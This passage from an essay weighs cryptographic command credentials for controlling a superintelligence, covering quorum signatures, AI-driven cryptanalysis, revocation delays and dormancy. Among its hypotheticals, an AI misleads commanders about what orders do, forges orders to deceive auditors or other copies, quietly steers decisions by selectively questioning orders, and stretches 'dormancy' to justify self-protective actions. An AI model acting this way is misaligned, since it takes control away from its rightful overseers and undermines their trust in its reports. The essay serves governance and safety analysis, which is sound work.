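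The AI might also obtain genuine signatures by misleading the commanders about what an order would do. They would probably depend on it to explain their orders, since few of them could work out the consequences alone. Five commanders could compare hashes, as people do at ICANN's ceremonies, to confirm that they had all signed the same text. But if all five had relied on the same misleading explanation, their five signatures would protect no better than one. They would need advice from people or systems that the AI could not influence, and such advice would be harder to get as orders became more complicated.

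### Can an AI forge the signatures?

AI systems are getting better at the mathematics that signatures depend on. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a signature method that NIST is considering as a defence against quantum computers. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years when Claude Mythos Preview improved on the best known attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. One researcher gave it occasional, mostly non-technical direction. The model found a previously unexploited symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK's keys. For the smallest keys, this cut the work of recovering a private key from about 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys are still out of reach, and no system in use relies on HAWK.

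The same model also sped up an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used method of encryption, by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack works on only seven of the full version's ten rounds of scrambling, so it threatens nobody's data. The time needed to check the attack is more relevant to command credentials. The model found it in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. If somebody claimed to have broken the commanders' signature method, the guardians might spend about a month not knowing whether to suspend the keys.

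On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. The findings are the most directly relevant so far to anyone choosing a new signature method, because ML-DSA, the US government's standard for signatures that can withstand quantum computers, relies on hard lattice problems. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers found that, at the sizes the standard uses, the new attack would need far more computing power than the best known attacks, which are already impractical. It would also need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a computer scientist at MIT, told NPR there was no reason to panic.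 Scott Aaronson, of the University of Texas at Austin, was more worried because AI is making discoveries so quickly.

Rumours had spread beforehand that an AI company had broken 2048-bit RSA, the kind of key ICANN uses for the root. *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* (Metz) reports that nobody has. Two days after Anthropic's announcement, three US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but that there was no immediate and widespread threat. It was unclear whether they meant Anthropic's work or something else (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The NSA, one of the three, sounded more alarmed in its own release, which called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat" (CBS News, *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*).

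No public evidence shows that an AI can forge the signatures that protect real systems. That is weak reassurance about a superintelligence, which would by definition be much better at mathematics than the models that found these attacks. Anthropic says that within a year, AI models went from being unable to break the most basic ciphers to finding flaws experts had missed.

A successful attack on the signature method would defeat the quorum. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), which introduces a set of tests for AI codebreaking, points out that a single break simultaneously invalidates every system built on the same method. If all 16 holders used ML-DSA, a thief who broke it could forge every holder's signature, and raising the quorum from five to nine would not help.

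The cryptographers on the review panel recommend combining methods with different mathematical foundations, and designing systems so that each method can be replaced quickly. Each commander could sign every order twice, once with ML-DSA and once with a method that relies only on a hash function, so that a forger would have to break both. ICANN expects a change of algorithm in the DNS to take about two years. Replacing a method should be easier for a superintelligence, because it would have far fewer verifiers than the internet has resolvers. But the guardians would have to introduce the new method with signatures made by the old one, before anybody exploited a weakness in the old one to introduce a different replacement. The superintelligence might find that weakness before the guardians did. AI can help the defenders too, and Metz reports that Google researchers used it to prove that the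 Signal messaging protocol is secure.

An AI that wanted to disobey could use forged orders to deceive others who check signatures, such as other copies of itself or the people who audit its records. It would have little use for a forged order addressed to itself. Some authentication codes are unbreakable however much computing power an attacker has, but the simplest of these require the verifier to know the sender's secret. A superintelligence that verified its orders this way could write orders that looked exactly like its commanders' own.

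### Orders that nobody can take back

Even with sound signatures, a revocation works only if it arrives before the harm. Microsoft revoked its stolen signing key after Storm-0558 had already used it to read mail. An obedient superintelligence might carry out a thief's order within minutes, and some orders, such as releasing a pathogen or destroying a satellite, cannot be undone.

The builders could add a waiting period. The AI would publish any order with irreversible effects, wait 72 hours, and carry it out only if the guardians had not suspended the keys. RFC 5011 uses the same idea for new keys. Discovery of the thefts described earlier took from six days (Ronin) to about a month (Storm-0558), so 72 hours would have been too short in each case. However, none of the victims had a published list of pending orders, and nine commanders who read such a list every day would quickly notice an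 order they had not signed.

Waiting is dangerous when the order is urgent, for example to intercept a missile. The commanders would want an exemption for emergencies, and a thief would call every order an emergency. Somebody also has to decide which orders are irreversible. People could do this for a dam, where the list of possible actions is short. For a superintelligence they would probably have to ask the AI, and a clever thief could break an irreversible plan into steps that each looked harmless.

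### Many copies and no browser maker

Developers run many copies of a model at once, so a superintelligence might have thousands of verifiers, each with its own list of who is in command. A few would probably miss a new list, just as some DNS resolvers still list KSK-2010. At the resolvers' rate of 3.5 per cent, 35 copies in 1,000 would keep obeying the thief. Some might be on offline machines, and others might be backups that somebody restored without knowing the list had changed.

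The daily statement from the guardians would help here, because a copy that missed the change would also lack a fresh statement and would stop. For the same reason, anyone who cut the connection between the guardians and the copies would stop all of them. Two resolvers that received different lists with the same version number would merely give different answers, but two copies could work against each other, each with properly signed orders.

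Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted certificate authorities without needing its consent, and operators of DNS resolvers could remove ICANN's key in the same way. In the illustrative scheme, no outsider can withdraw trust from a key, so the theft of four guardians' keys cannot be reversed.

The people who run the data centres or train the AI are the obvious candidates to restore control after credentials are stolen. While they can still write a new list of authorised keys into the AI's memory, they outrank the guardians, so an honest description of the scheme would count them among the holders. They might be a handful of engineers with ordinary passwords. If the AI could prevent changes to its own memory, there would be no such back door, but also no way to recover from a theft. Several superintelligences from different developers might keep each other in check, as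 browser makers did with certificate authorities, provided that the same thief or flaw had not reached them all.

### When a properly signed order looks wrong

Chrome caught the false Google certificate because it had its own information about Google. A superintelligence could know far more about its commanders, and might notice that an order was out of character or would harm the people who had supposedly signed it. An AI that never questions a valid signature will also obey a thief who has stolen the key, so there is a strong case for letting it use what it knows.

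But once the AI may act on its doubts, five valid signatures no longer guarantee that it will obey. Suppose one order in 10,000 comes from a thief, and the AI questions 99 per cent of the thief's orders but also 1 per cent of genuine ones. For each of the thief's orders it catches, it will question about 100 genuine orders. A superintelligence should make fewer mistakes, but the orders it found strangest would include those that rightful commanders gave in a crisis, when they most needed it to act. Commanders who had dealt with 100 false alarms would probably want a way to override the next one. If the override required only signatures from the same five keys, the thief could use it too.

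An AI with aims of its own could also misuse the right to question orders. If the commanders were choosing between two plans and it raised doubts about the same one every time, it would in effect be choosing for them, and this would look like diligence to observers. A thief could also exploit the AI's judgment by giving it forged evidence against the real commanders.

Anthropic already allows its models more judgment of this kind than OpenAI does. A compromise for the illustrative scheme would be to let the AI pause a suspicious order and refer it to the guardians, without letting it substitute an action of its own choice. This would help protect against a thief who has the commanders' keys but not the guardians'. However, it would also give the guardians a say over individual orders, which the scheme was meant to prevent.

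Stopping can also do harm. An AI that kept the sluice gates shut during a flood while it waited for four guardians to answer could drown people downstream. The compromise therefore suits irreversible orders that can wait, but it works badly in emergencies. For those, the builders would have to decide in advance whether they feared a thief or a delay more. No rule can both protect against thieves and ensure complete obedience, because the AI would have to treat identical signatures differently.

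### A safeguard or a prize?

Whether formal credentials make a seizure of power less likely depends largely on what they replace. Without them, somebody would still control a superintelligence, perhaps a few engineers who could change its training or a chief executive who could tell them to. A formal scheme names the holders, requires five of them to agree, and leaves signed orders that investigators could examine afterwards. It also settles some disputes about authority in advance. Alexander Haig said he was in control after President Reagan was shot, but under such a scheme his claim would have carried no authority without five signatures.

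The argument against command credentials builds on Davidson and colleagues' worry that AI could free a would-be dictator from needing the cooperation of soldiers and officials. If a command credential existed, a plotter would know to get that instead. Five people, though many for sharing a key, are very few to run a country. A signed order also looks official, which might discourage bystanders from resisting an illegitimate ruler.

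The earlier estimates also assume that each holder has a 1 per cent chance of being corruptible, but that chance would surely rise with the amount a thief was willing to spend. The money in the Ronin bridge was enough to attract North Korean hackers, if the FBI is right. The best-funded intelligence services would target the holders of a superintelligence's keys, using threats against their families as well as bribes. If the chance rose to 10 per cent, the probability of a corrupt quorum of guardians would go from 1 in 3 million to about 1 in 370. At 20 per cent it would be 1 in 30.

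A quorum also does not restrain its own members. If five rightful commanders decided to keep power permanently, every order they gave would be valid, and only the guardians could stop them, if they were willing to. The guardians might owe their appointments to the same politicians.

Credentials are better than informal control by a few insiders, because they at least make it harder for one person to take over unnoticed, but they are worse than an arrangement in which no small group can command that much power. Giving each credential a narrow scope would make it less worth stealing. How much this would help with a superintelligence is unclear, since several narrow permissions might add up to a broad one.

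### When nobody can command

If a superintelligence followed RFC 5011's default and stopped checking signatures after losing its last trust anchor, it would obey anyone. If it kept following its last orders instead, nobody could correct them. The illustrative scheme avoids both outcomes because orders expire, after which the AI starts nothing new.

The case for a dormant AI is that people can usually recover when it does nothing, either by going back to doing the work themselves or by building another system with new keys. They may not be able to recover from what a superintelligence does with no one in charge. Dormancy also limits what an attacker gains by killing the key holders, since their deaths do not transfer command to anyone.

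Dormancy can still serve an enemy. A state with its own superintelligence would gain a great deal by forcing a rival's into dormancy, and it could work out from the scheme how many people it would have to kill. The threat alone might be enough for blackmail. The rule that a dormant AI "starts nothing new" is also less clear than it sounds. An AI that runs a power grid makes new decisions every second, and one that is halfway through an operation may do more damage by stopping than by finishing. An AI might also reasonably decide that protecting its own computers from intruders was part of staying dormant, and then justify many other actions in the same way.

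The builders could sign a short list of caretaker tasks in advance, such as keeping the grid stable and the water clean. When the AI had no commanders, it would continue only these tasks. This would make hospitals and cities safer, but the order would never expire, and nobody could amend it after the holders died. The list would fit the world less well over time, and commanders would be tempted to keep adding to it.

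The strongest objection to dormancy is dependence on the AI, which grows with time. A country could probably manage without a superintelligence after using it for a week, but could not once it had closed its other control rooms. ICANN put switching off signature checks last among its options in 2020 for much the same reason. The holders could test for dependence by suspending the AI for a day every few months, while somebody could still switch it back on, and seeing what broke.
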